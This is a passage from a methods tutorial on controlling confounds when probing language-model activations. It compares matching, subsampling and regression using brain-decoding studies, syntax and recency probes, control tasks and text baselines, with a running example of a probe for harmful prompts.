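Matching discards data. With N prompts and correlation r, making the cells equal leaves N·(1 − r) prompts, so 1,000 prompts shrink to 400 at r = 0.6 and to 50 at r = 0.95. The expected accuracy does not change with r, but the estimate becomes less certain as r rises. For the target-only feature, the standard deviation due to the choice of test prompts rises from 1.2 points with 1,000 prompts to 1.8 with 400. Weighting instead keeps every prompt and, at r = 0.6, gives each one in the two large cells a quarter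 of the weight of those in the small cells. The resulting accuracy estimate is about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted prompts.

The test prompts need matching too. If a researcher trains the probe on matched prompts but tests it on the original mixture, the feature that encodes both format and harmfulness scores 88% again, because the two still agree in most of the test prompts.

### When a cell is empty

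Matching requires overlap, meaning that every value of the confound in the comparison must occur in every class. At r = 1 there is no overlap, since there are no harmful prose prompts and no harmless lists, and N·(1 − r) is zero. Sahoo and colleagues' data also have no overlap, because each type of reasoning has its own benchmark. On such data, a researcher may mistake residualisation's 50% for a finding, but matching produces no score, so the problem is harder to miss.

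Suppose the dataset contains harmful lists but no harmful prose, so only one cell is empty. The researcher can still compare harmful with harmless lists, but the conclusion applies only to lists. A regression that includes the target could also use the harmless prose prompts, but only by assuming that format shifts harmful and harmless activations equally. The researcher can't test this assumption with the existing data. The remaining option is to write harmful prose prompts.

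### Constructed sentences and syntax probes

Writing new inputs also lets researchers separate two confounds that are correlated in natural data. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* for the structural probe, which is designed to recover the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. The probe applies a linear transformation to the difference between two words' activations, and is trained so that the squared length of the result approximates the number of links between them in the sentence's syntactic tree. An algorithm then joins all the words into the tree with the smallest total length, and a true link counts as correct if that tree contains it.

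In natural text, most linked words are neighbours, so a probe can do well by linking words that stand close together. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained probes on English web text, using activations from two 7-billion-parameter language models and the older BERT-large. Accuracy fell for links between distant words and for links deep in the tree. Distance and depth may vary together, so the researchers generated 80,000 test sentences in which they could control both.

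One experiment varied the distance between subject and verb by placing adverbs between them, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The adverbs lengthen the gap without adding a noun that the probe could mistake for the subject. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

To vary depth, Diego-Simón and colleagues nested clauses inside one another and scored the innermost subject and verb, such as "fox" and "chases" in "The cat that the fox chases moves". These two words are adjacent however many clauses surround them. Accuracy still fell as nesting increased, about as much as it did with distance. The trained probes did no better here than distances between the raw activations, which the researchers attribute to the two words being adjacent.

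Without this control, the effect of depth would have appeared reversed. When the researchers compared the outer and inner subject–verb pairs of nested sentences, accuracy was higher for the deeper, inner pairs because their subjects and verbs are closer together. Proximity caused errors even in simple sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", and across such sentences wrong analyses outnumbered correct ones.

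These results show that the probe depends on distance, but not that the language model fails to represent distant links. Diego-Simón and colleagues mention that the probes' training text contained mostly short links, and that the models may encode syntax nonlinearly. The test sentences are also odd in ways that the matching did not control for. In one, a player "swiftly happily joyfully silently gently quietly and nervously hears" an artist, and a model may process such a string differently from ordinary English of the same length.

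### Subsampling on several statistics: training recency

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) asked in *Fresh in Memory* whether a language model's activations reveal when it learned something. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model could not draw on what it already knew. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on this data in stages, each covering a different group of people. They then gave the model questions whose wording did not appear in the fine-tuning data, such as what a given string means, and trained logistic regression probes on the activations. With six stages of fine-tuning, the probes distinguished people in the first stage from people in the last with about 90% accuracy. They tested the probes on people who were in the model's fine-tuning data but not in the probes' training data.

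A probe could separate the earlier and later groups simply because recent material produces larger activations or more confident predictions. In a model with two stages, the average length (norm) of the activation vector at the last token was 15.43 for the earlier group and 16.14 for the later one. But at another position, where the average was 11.31 for both groups, a probe still reached about 70% accuracy.

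Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also balanced whole distributions in the two-stage model. For each activation, they computed the norm, the largest value, and the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of its entries. They divided the range of each of these statistics into bins, giving a six-dimensional grid of cells. In every cell that contained both groups, they discarded examples until the groups were the same size. This also balances combinations, such as a high norm together with a high kurtosis. They did the same with seven statistics of the model's output, including the entropy of its next-token prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is.

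Balancing shrinks the training set, which makes a probe worse regardless of the confound. The study therefore compared each balanced probe with one trained on a random subset of the same size and one trained on all the data. Balancing the activation statistics lowered accuracy more than random discarding did at only two or three of the last ten token positions. At the others, the two probes had similar accuracy, far above 50%. Balancing the output statistics had a larger effect, at two positions. The study plots these accuracies by position and gives no overall figure.

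The researchers also generated 20 continuations from each position and balanced measures of their uncertainty and variety across classes. This lowered accuracy by several points at most positions, so the model's predictions about later text account for a small part of the signal.

The researchers tested all the probes on the same unbalanced test set. A direction that carries both recency and the size of the activation can therefore still score higher because of size, like the feature that returned to 88% above. But a probe that used only the balanced statistics would have averaged about 50%, so the main conclusion holds. Leaving the test set unbalanced also keeps probes from benefiting from differences that balancing can create between the groups. The six statistics are computed from the activation, so if recent people have higher values in one dimension, forcing the mean over all dimensions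 to be equal selects recent people with lower values elsewhere.

Variables that nobody balanced could still explain the result. The post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports that a linear map from the activations can predict the model's logit (its raw score) for the correct token, with R² above 0.6 in most later layers. If the model has lower loss on recent material, a recency probe might be detecting the lower loss rather than recency. The statistics Krasheninnikov and colleagues list cover the model's confidence and the likelihood of earlier tokens, but not its loss on the correct answer. The model can be equally confident about two groups and still be right more often about one of them.

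### Matched controls: word categories

He and colleagues used matched controls to find out when a model's output layer learns word categories. This layer, the readout, has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of its row and the final activation. The probes classified these rows rather than activations, but the problem of confounds is the same.

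For each of 35 categories from the lexical database WordNet, such as nouns for animals, the study trained a logistic probe to distinguish the category's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. The rest includes punctuation and word fragments, whereas the category contains only whole words, so a probe could succeed without detecting meaning. The researchers therefore drew control sets matched to each category by bins of frequency, length, row norm, spacing (whether the token begins with a space) and token type, and relaxed the match when a bin was empty. As a second null, they shuffled the category labels within the bins. They ran each null 20 times per category, the fewest runs that allow p < 0.05, at each of 32 checkpoints in the training of Pythia-160M.

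The median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, with chance at 0.5) rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. By step 512 of 143,000, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both nulls, and by step 1,000 all of them did. The median category's margin over its threshold grew from 0.170 at step 512 to 0.272 at the final checkpoint, so the bins explain little of the late accuracy.

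The random control sets did not account for spelling variants. "Dog" and "dog" are different tokens with similar rows, and 37% of the category tokens in the test sets had a variant in the training set. A random control set would contain few such pairs, so the nulls could not reveal the advantage the variants gave. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the final median fell to 0.841. One category, nouns for relations, stayed at 0.500 throughout, so its earlier success had come entirely from variants. The researchers did not rerun the nulls with the new split, but 34 of the 35 categories still exceeded the old thresholds from step 1,000 onward.

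### Matching on many variables

Each additional variable divides the data further. Suppose a large dataset has several two-valued confounds, each correlated with the target at 0.6, as format is in the example, and independent of one another within each class. Exact matching on one confound keeps 40% of the data, on three 21%, on five 12%, and on nine 4%.

Matching is even harder on statistics that take many values. Krasheninnikov and colleagues divided each of six statistics into bins. Their coarsest grid, with five bins per statistic, has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, more than the 12,800 examples available for training a probe. Their finest, with 75 bins per statistic, has about 178 billion. Some cells still contain both groups because examples cluster, but finer bins leave fewer usable examples, while coarser bins allow the groups to differ within a bin. The researchers therefore tried a range of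 bin sizes.

Matching also leaves the probe to train on unusual examples. If recent material tends to produce large activations, matching on activation size favours people from earlier periods whose activations are unusually large and recent people whose activations are unusually small. And if recency itself causes the larger activations, matching removes part of what the researcher wanted to study, as does residualising on a consequence of the target.

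Such selection can change the result even in the simple example. Suppose a network encodes harmfulness in lists, with a = 1, but not in prose, and does not encode format. With the cut-off at zero, the probe detects 77% of the harmful prompts as collected, because 80% of them are lists. In the matched subset, only half of the harmful prompts are lists, so the probe detects 67%. Both figures are correct, but a researcher who wants to know how a monitor would perform on the original prompts needs the 77% figure.

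## Comparisons of controls in brain decoding

Neuroscientists had to choose between subtraction and matching before language-model researchers did, and some applied both to the same brain scans. In one study, matching left the original decoding score unchanged or raised it, while a common form of subtraction lowered it to below chance.

### Four analyses of the same scans

Snoek and colleagues decoded gender from the brain scans of 217 people, 122 women and 95 men, with overall brain size as the confound. Each person had a grey matter map with 412,473 measurements and a white matter map with 128,340. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns a linear boundary, as logistic regression does. They scored it by ten-fold cross-validation with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are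 correct. They put chance at 0.5.

Brain size correlated with gender at 0.59 when estimated from grey matter and 0.65 when estimated from white matter. A classifier given only brain size scored about 0.8. The results below come from the 2018 preprint of the study.

| Analysis | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Brain size only, no scan | 0.78–0.81 |
| Scan, no control | up to about 0.85 |
| Scan, subsampling | similar to no control, and often higher |
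| Scan, regression on the whole dataset | below 0.5 for all white-matter analyses and some grey-matter ones |
| Scan, regression inside each fold | about 0.70 |

Snoek and colleagues had expected a working control to lower the score but leave it above chance. Only regression inside each fold did so, and they conclude in the published version that, of the methods they tested, only this one appeared to control the confound properly.

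The score of 0.70 is good evidence that the scans contain information about gender beyond what brain size predicts linearly. At these correlations, residualisation removes 35–42% of the class difference even from a feature that encodes only gender, so the drop from 0.85 does not measure how much the original classifier relied on brain size.

### Why subsampling raised the score

To balance the data, Snoek and colleagues excluded participants until gender and brain size were no longer significantly correlated (p > 0.1). This left 117 participants for the grey-matter analysis and 131 for the white-matter analysis. Losing 40–46% of the data should have made the classifier worse.

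Snoek and colleagues explained the improvement from subsampling by testing classifiers trained on the retained people on both the discarded people and retained people held out from training. The classifiers did better on the retained people, so subsampling had removed people who were hard to classify. They also generated 1,000 artificial datasets and picked the one in which subsampling helped most. Subsampling raised accuracy on that dataset from 0.589 to 0.801, and the classifier got 75% of the discarded cases wrong but only 20% of the retained ones.

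Subsampling removes the hard cases even though it selects only on gender and brain size. The numerical example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the feature encodes harmfulness with a = 1, but lists lower it slightly, so b = −0.5. Most harmful prompts are lists, so format partly hides the harmfulness, and accuracy without a control is 74%. Subsampling to equal cells discards 600 prompts, all of them harmful lists or harmless prose. In these prompts, format and harmfulness push the feature in opposite directions, and the probe classifies only 69% of them correctly. On the remaining 400, accuracy is 81%.

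Snoek and colleagues call the increase a bias and compare it to circular analysis, because the selection uses the whole dataset, including the people later used as test cases. However, both figures in the numerical example are correct, and the error would be reporting 81% as the accuracy on the original mixture. In Snoek and colleagues' simulations with almost no true signal, subsampling left the score at chance, so it exaggerated existing signals without creating false ones.

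### Why whole-data regression fell below chance

A classifier that finds no signal should score about 50%. It can score reliably below that only if it learns a relation in the training data that reverses in the test data. Regressing the confound out of the whole dataset can produce this reversal from pure noise.

In the simplest case, the confound and target coincide. Suppose each class has ten prompts, and the researcher regresses the confound out of all 20 before splitting each class into eight training prompts and two test prompts. The residuals in each class then sum to zero in every dimension. If the eight training prompts of one class average +0.1 in some dimension, the two test prompts must average −0.4. A difference-in-means direction from the training prompts therefore always points the wrong way for the test prompts. More dimensions make the error more consistent. In Snoek and colleagues'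 simulation with a perfect correlation and 1,000 features of pure noise, accuracy was 0%.

At lower correlations between the confound and the target (r), the constraint is weaker but still present. In a finite sample, noise features correlate with the target by accident, some positively and some negatively. Whole-data regression multiplies the spread of these accidental correlations by about √(1 − r²), a 24% reduction at r = 0.65. When a feature's correlation across the whole dataset is smaller than chance would produce, a positive correlation in the training set is more likely to be accompanied by a negative one in the test set. In 500 simulated null datasets, Snoek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the spread of the correlations and accuracy.

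Fitting the regression only to the training prompts fixes this problem, because the test residuals no longer have to cancel the training residuals. In the simulations, this returned accuracy on noise to 50% for every number of features and every strength of confounding.

The bias matters most when it hides a real effect without producing a suspicious score. If true signal raises accuracy by ten points and the bias lowers it by ten, the researcher sees chance accuracy and reports that the confound explained everything. Snoek and colleagues suspect that this happened in a 2013 study by Todd and colleagues, who could decode which of two rules a person was following, but not after they regressed out reaction time over the whole dataset. Woolgar and colleagues (2014) instead included reaction time in the model that estimated the brain's response on each trial, and could decode the rules in many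 regions.

### Eight pipelines and a shifting confound

More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, compared the two forms of regression on recordings of the resting brain, again decoding sex with brain size and age as confounds. They also varied whether and when to z-score the features (rescale each one to mean 0 and variance 1). With no control, they either z-scored or did not. With each form of regression, they z-scored before it, after it, or not at all, for eight pipelines in total.

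The classifiers were trained on data from 377 young adults, using two kinds of features: 160 measures of how uniformly activity fluctuates within a brain region, and 12,720 correlations in activity between pairs of regions. Without a control, the AUROC was 0.838 for the regional measures and 0.874 for the correlations. Both forms of regression lowered performance, but whole-data regression lowered it more, to near chance. Doing the regression before or after z-scoring made no difference.

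More and colleagues then tested the classifiers on 54 other people from the same project, and performance was closer to the estimate from regression within folds. The sample is small (an accuracy of 70% on 54 people has a standard error of about six points), but the result agrees with Snoek and colleagues' simulations. More and colleagues argue that whole-data regression gives a lower score because it removes the confound more aggressively, and they mention that Pervaiz and colleagues (2020) consider this an advantage. However, the reversal between training and test data also lowers the score on pure noise, where there is no confound to remove, so a lower score is not a sign of a stricter control.

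The control also changed which features looked important. The between-region correlations with the largest weights were less related to brain size after regression than before. Similarly, a researcher who uses probe weights to locate information in a network could find it in different places from the same activations, depending on the control.

A further test used 484 people from another project, with a different scanner and ages from 6 to 85 instead of 22 to 37. The relation between brain size and the features may differ in this sample, which More and colleagues call confound shift. They tried four ways to correct the new data: applying the regression from the training sample, fitting a new regression to the whole new sample, fitting new regressions within folds of it, and fitting one regression to both samples pooled.

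For the 54 people from the original project, the training regression worked best. For the 484 others, pooling gave the highest performance for the measures within regions, but brain size still correlated with the corrected features in both samples, so the confound may have contributed to that performance. For the correlations between regions, pooling performed worst. A pooled regression fits a single slope for each feature, so it leaves some of the confound in both samples if their slopes differ.

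A shift in format's effect on a feature can raise or lower the probe's accuracy, even when the encoding of harmfulness stays the same. In the numerical example, the feature that encodes both harmfulness and format has a = b = 1. The regression estimates a slope of 1.6 from the training prompts and subtracts 1.6·c. On similar prompts, the probe's accuracy is 71%. If format has twice the effect in a new dataset (b = 2), the same subtraction leaves y + 0.4·c plus noise, and accuracy rises to 88%. If format has no effect there (b = 0), the subtraction leaves y − 1.6·c plus noise, and accuracy falls to 42%.

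More and colleagues argue that the confound cannot explain the performance of a model trained on confound-free features, even if some of the confound remains in the new data. The case of b = 2 is a counterexample. The probe puts weight on the feature because of harmfulness, and the format information left in the new data affects the score through that weight.

### A balanced design that scores 0%

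Regression is not the only way to create opposite patterns in training and test data. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, obtained the same failure from a carefully balanced experiment. In their example, a person sees conditions A and B once in each of four runs. To control for order, A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two. The brain does not distinguish the conditions at all, but its response is 10 in the first trial of every run and 20 in the second:

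| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Condition B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The means of A and B are equal, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. A decoding study would typically use leave-one-run-out cross-validation, which trains on three runs and tests on the fourth. When run 1 is the test run, the training values are 10, 20 and 20 for A, and 20, 10 and 10 for B. The training means are 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B, so the classifier learns that high values indicate A. But in run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so it classifies both incorrectly. The same happens when each of the other runs is the test run, so accuracy is 0%.

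The error arose because the experiment was balanced as a whole but not within each run. Holding out one run for testing therefore leaves the training set unbalanced in the opposite direction from the test run. Adding participants does not help, because the error recurs in each of them.

An ordinary check can miss a confound. Suppose reaction times are 100 milliseconds in first trials and 200 milliseconds in second trials. A t-test finds the same mean for conditions A and B, so the researcher concludes that reaction time is not a confound. Görgen and colleagues therefore recommend applying the same analysis used on the brain data to other data, and they describe three kinds of such tests.

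The first kind of control uses variables from the experimental design as input. In the example, the cross-validated classifier gets 0% accuracy when given the trial number (1 or 2), which identifies order as the problem. It gets 100% when given the condition, so the analysis can detect a real difference, and 50% when given the run number. The second kind uses other measurements, such as reaction times, which also give 0% here. The third uses simulated noise, which should average 50% and produce significant results at the intended rate. The first and third kinds need no recordings, so researchers can run them before collecting data.

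The same tests can show whether a fix works. One option is to choose the order at random in each run. Accuracy on the trial number then averages 50% over many experiments, but it is 0% in three-eighths of them, 75% in half, and 100% in one-eighth. Another option is to leave out two runs at a time, one with each order, which gives 50% in every experiment.

Görgen and colleagues also found a problem in real data from 17 people who pressed a button with the left or right hand. Each run contained 12 left and 3 right presses, and they averaged the responses for each side before training a linear classifier. The classifier appeared to decode the side across large parts of the brain within two seconds of the press, although the measured blood-flow signal takes about four seconds to respond. When they ran the same analysis on 10,000 sets of random numbers, 33% of the results were significant at the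 5% level. With equal numbers of presses, the rate was 5.4%.

The cause was a difference in variance. An average of 3 trials has twice the standard deviation of an average of 12, even if all trials come from the same distribution. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, both means are 0, and sampling error places the classifier's cut-off at 0.5. If the classifier labels values below the cut-off as 12-trial averages and values above it as 3-trial averages, it is right 57% of the time. Regressing out the number of trials would not fix this, because it equalises only the means.

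### Five tests under each control

Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) used Görgen and colleagues' approach to choose a control in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*. They predicted alcohol misuse at age 22 from brain scans taken at ages 14, 19 and 22. Sex and recruitment site were confounds because men and participants from some of the eight sites were more likely to drink heavily, and a classifier could predict both sex and site from the scans.

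For each control, they used the same classifiers to make five predictions: misuse, sex and site from the scan, and misuse from sex and from site. If regression works, sex and site should no longer be predictable from the scan. If balancing works, they should still be predictable from the scan, but misuse should not be predictable from either of them. Without a control, all four predictions involving a confound were significantly better than chance.

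In some cases, nonlinear classifiers could still detect a confound after linear regression, a failure described in the section on residualisation. After subsampling, sex and site no longer predicted misuse, but the main result also lost its significance. Rane and colleagues attribute this to the loss of 100–250 people from the training data. They chose oversampling, which repeatedly draws people from the smaller groups until the groups are equal in size, because it also stopped the confounds from predicting misuse but didn't discard data. They oversampled only after separating training and test data, since copies of one person in both would inflate the score.

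On 147 held-out people, the final classifiers predicted misuse with a balanced accuracy of 73–78%. An earlier study of the same cohort, which used linear regression as its control, reached only 56–58%. Rane and colleagues think the control contributed to the difference, but the earlier study also used fewer brain regions and a different definition of misuse, so the comparison does not isolate the control's effect.

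Rane and colleagues balanced only the training data, so sex and site could still correlate with misuse among the test participants, and their tests could miss the effect on accuracy. In the numerical example, leaving the test prompts unbalanced added 14 points to the accuracy of the feature that encodes both harmfulness and format. A classifier trained to predict harmfulness from format alone would still score 50%, because the two are unrelated in the balanced training data. The check on balancing would therefore pass despite the 14-point increase.

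When Rane and colleagues trained their models on some recruitment sites and tested them on others, none of the results was significant. This could be because the models relied on site, or because the relation between brain structure and drinking differs between countries. Their own reading is closer to the second explanation, since their models did worst on participants from Dublin and Nottingham in both experiments.

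### Adjusting the predictions or the test set

Rane and colleagues draw on an objection by Dinga and colleagues (2020), who argue that regressing a confound out of each feature is insufficient because a classifier can learn information that linear regression does not remove. Dinga and colleagues propose controlling for the confound in the classifier's predictions instead. The researcher trains a classifier on the unadjusted features, then measures how much its predictions on held-out data add to what the confound already explains about the target.

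We can calculate exact values for the numerical example by treating the feature itself as the prediction and measuring success by R², the share of the target's variance that a linear regression explains. Format alone gives an R² of 0.36. The "beyond format" column shows how much R² increases when we add the feature to a regression on format.

| What the feature encodes | Explained by the feature | Of which beyond format | Of which shared with format |
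|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Target only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The values beyond format distinguish the format-only feature from the other two, and they are equal for the two networks that encode harmfulness equally strongly. The shared part remains ambiguous, as the target-only feature shows, but the researcher can report it instead of silently removing it. When a nonlinear classifier extracts a confound from the features, the confound also influences the classifier's predictions, where the researcher can measure it. The adjustment can still miss this influence if it assumes a linear relation between the predictions and the confound when the actual relation is curved.

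This method evaluates one trained classifier and does not find the best one. An uncontrolled probe gives weight to dimensions that encode format, and noise in those dimensions enters its predictions, so the increase in R² can understate how much information the activations contain about the target. This is consistent with Pfeuffer and colleagues' proof that correcting a model's predictions does not correct its weights.

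Chyzhyk and colleagues (2018) control for the confound by selecting a test set in which target and confound are as close to independent as possible, then training the classifier on the remaining data. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a researcher could test on 25 prompts from each cell and train on the other 900. The expected accuracies would be the same as on the matched subset.

This reverses Rane and colleagues' procedure by balancing the test data instead of the training data. The probe can still learn to use format, but doing so no longer improves its score. Taking balanced cases out of the training data raises the correlation there from 0.60 to 0.67, which makes the probe even more likely to rely on format. More and colleagues object that such sampling methods lose data and become impractical with small samples and many confounds.

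### Which lessons apply to language models

Cross-validation works the same way on activations as on brain scans, so a researcher who regresses the confound out of all activations before splitting the prompts will get the downward bias that Snoek and colleagues found. The conditions for this bias are common in probing, where a dataset may have a few hundred prompts, activations with several thousand dimensions, and a confound that correlates strongly with the target.

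Experiments with paired prompts can fail in the same way as Görgen and colleagues' four-run example. Suppose each pair has a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. If the harmful request is in the test set and its partner is in the training set, the training set contains that topic only with the label "harmless". A probe that uses topic will tend to mislabel the harmful request, so careful matching can lower accuracy to below 50%. Keeping both members of a pair in the same fold prevents this. Görgen and colleagues likewise warn against separating patients from their matched controls.

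Their button-press result also applies to probes that average activations over all the tokens of a prompt. If tokens varied independently around a common mean, the average over 3 tokens would have twice the standard deviation of the average over 12. A linear probe could then separate short prompts from long ones to some extent, even if both had the same mean activation. Running the same pipeline on random vectors, with the real prompt lengths, would reveal this. This check takes little computation, because the language model does not have to run.

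The choice between regression and subsampling matters less for language models, because researchers can often avoid it. Snoek and colleagues could not change a participant's brain size, but a researcher can rewrite a numbered list as prose and run the model again. Including every prompt in both formats makes harmfulness and format uncorrelated without discarding any data. The preprint by Snoek and colleagues extended their criticism of subsampling to designs balanced in advance. That criticism is strong when researchers recruit only women with large brains and men with small ones, but much weaker when every prompt stays in the dataset in both formats.

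Rewriting prompts can't control every confound. Some are properties of the model's response to a prompt, such as the norm of the activation or the model's confidence in its next token. As with brain size, researchers can measure these but can't set them directly, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues had to subsample on such statistics. Others are hard to separate from the target by rewriting, since a rewritten harmful request may also become less harmful.

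Trial order matters less for a model with fixed weights, because nothing carries over between prompts run separately. Shifts between datasets remain a problem, as they were for More and colleagues. A numbered list may affect the activations differently in short exam questions than in long conversations, so a regression fitted to one set of prompts may remove too little or too much of the confound from another.

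## Baselines: comparing the probe with something simpler

A researcher can also leave the activations and the data as they are and measure how well something simpler predicts the target. The common baselines are shuffled labels, random labels that a probe can memorise, the words of the prompt, and general associations between words. Each rules out a different explanation, so a probe can beat one baseline but not another.

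### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Training a probe on shuffled labels measures the accuracy it can reach through chance and overfitting. A probe that detects only a confound can still exceed that accuracy, as the format-only feature showed.

A probe can also score well by memorising words. In part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, many words nearly always have the same tag. A probe that can identify a word from its activation can therefore learn the tags word by word. Testing on new sentences doesn't prevent this, since the same words occur in them.

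Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a baseline for this problem. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising words and memorising the assignment. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

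| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger neural network are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the activations encode grammar. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting what such probes can learn, did not reliably improve selectivity.

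Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which could explain its small lead in accuracy.

A probe can pass both tests and still rely entirely on a confound. Suppose the prompts in the numerical example cover many topics, and a control task gives each topic a random label. The format-only feature scores 70% on harmfulness but 50% on the control task, because it contains no information about topic. Its selectivity is 20 points, all due to format. Like shuffling, a control task breaks the label's link to both the confound and the target, so the result doesn't show which of them the probe uses. A simple confound makes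 passing easier, because the probe can use it without memorising anything.

### Classifiers that read only the text

A text baseline is a classifier trained on the prompts themselves, with the same labels and split as the probe. A bag-of-words classifier receives only how many times each word occurs. TF-IDF is a version that gives less weight to words found in many texts. In a sentence-embedding baseline, a separate network turns each prompt into one vector, which the classifier takes as input.

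*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) probed five language models for five factors that affect blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally. The probes beat shuffled labels in all five models, but Yu and colleagues report that the probes beat a TF-IDF classifier across most layers only in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. With shuffled labels as the only baseline, the results for the two smallest models would have looked as sound as the results for these three.

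The margin also depends on which text baseline the researcher picks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) probed for the kind of thinking a question requires, using 188 questions for each of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an education research scheme that runs from remembering to creating. Probes reached about 90% accuracy, against 73% for TF-IDF, 62% for sentence embeddings and 16.7% for guessing. The margin is about 17 points over TF-IDF but about 28 over sentence embeddings, even though sentence embeddings sound like the more demanding baseline.

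Either margin is evidence that the activations contain more than these classifiers could extract, but the extra information need not be about levels of thinking. The questions came from two sources, student queries in computer science and a set of multiple-choice questions, and the reported controls cover wording and length but not source. For length, Raimondi and Gabbrielli rely on a test that found no significant difference between levels, but its p-value (0.053) is so close to the threshold that the result is poor evidence that the levels are balanced in length.

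### What activations add to a baseline

Conditional probing trains one classifier on the baseline's information alone and another on that information together with the activations. The difference between their scores measures what the activations add. Subtracting the baseline's score from that of a probe trained on the activations alone is a cruder comparison, because the two may succeed on different prompts.

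In the numerical example, a classifier that knows only the format is right 80% of the time. Adding the activation gives these results:

| What the feature encodes | Probe alone | Probe minus baseline | Format and activation together | Added by the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 70% | −10 | 80% | 0 |
| Target only | 84% | +4 | 89% | +9 |
| Both | 88% | +8 | 89% | +9 |

The last two networks encode harmfulness equally strongly, but plain subtraction makes one look twice as good as the other. Conditional probing gives them the same result because the combined classifier can use the known format to cancel the format in the activation. It also fails when format and harmfulness coincide perfectly, because the baseline already scores 100% and no activation can improve on it.

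### Static word vectors and four published claims

A bag-of-words classifier trained on a few hundred prompts has no information about words that don't appear in them. Static word vectors, the fixed word embeddings of older language systems, supply some. They are computed from which words occur near one another in a large body of text, so "ache" and "sore" have similar vectors. Each word has the same vector in every context, and the baseline averages the vectors of the words in a name or sentence, which discards word order.

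In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran four published analyses on three sets of static word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText). Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) predicted the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction for pain in 25 open-weight models, and Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the range of results for the static vectors and for the language models.

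| Target | Measure | Static word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place: coordinates | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Time: year of death | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Pain, natural sentences | AUROC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Pain, template sentences | AUROC | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Emotion, 12 classes | AUROC | 0.84–0.88 | not tested on these stories |

Probes on static vectors score far above chance in every row, even though no network has processed the sentence. Probes on language models do better in every row with a comparison. For place and time, this advantage remains when Barenholtz reduces the activations to 300 dimensions, the size of the static vectors. Averaging the vectors that enter Llama-2's first layer gives an R² of only 0.52–0.60, so most of the advantage comes from the network processing the name in context.

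The emotion row is a looser test because the original stories were not public. Barenholtz instead used 709 stories that another researcher had generated with Qwen2.5-7B under the same instruction, never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. Classifying held-out stories with static vectors gave the right emotion 41–51% of the time, against 8.3% for guessing. Directions built only from the vectors of the emotion words reached 28–33%. The instruction had kept the emotion word out of the stories but not the vocabulary that usually surrounds it. On a collection of Reddit comments, deleting every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01, so safety researchers who filter telltale words from their prompts may not remove the confound.

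### Countries, centuries and maps

A high R² for coordinates may mean that the network contains a map, or only that its activations identify a place's country and the probe learns where each country is from the training coordinates. Barenholtz tested the second explanation with a predictor that is given only the true country and outputs the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. It reaches an R² of 0.96–0.97. The country names are unordered labels, so the geography comes entirely from the training coordinates. For historical figures, the century alone gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

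Barenholtz therefore measured how well each probe ordered places within their own country. The correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for the smaller Pythia-2.8B, and 0.06 for GloVe. For dates within the same century, no correlation exceeded 0.12. Replacing each of the Llama-2 probe's predictions with its average prediction for the correct country raised the R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93, so the ordering within countries contributed little to the score.

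However, learning the order of places within countries would have improved the probe's fit very little, since differences between countries make up about 96% of the variance. When Barenholtz removed everything that country membership predicted from Llama-2's activations and trained a new probe, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude, and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The activations contain considerably more local geography than the first probe used. The conclusion that models order places poorly within countries applies to the first probe, and a different control on the same activations gives a more favourable result.

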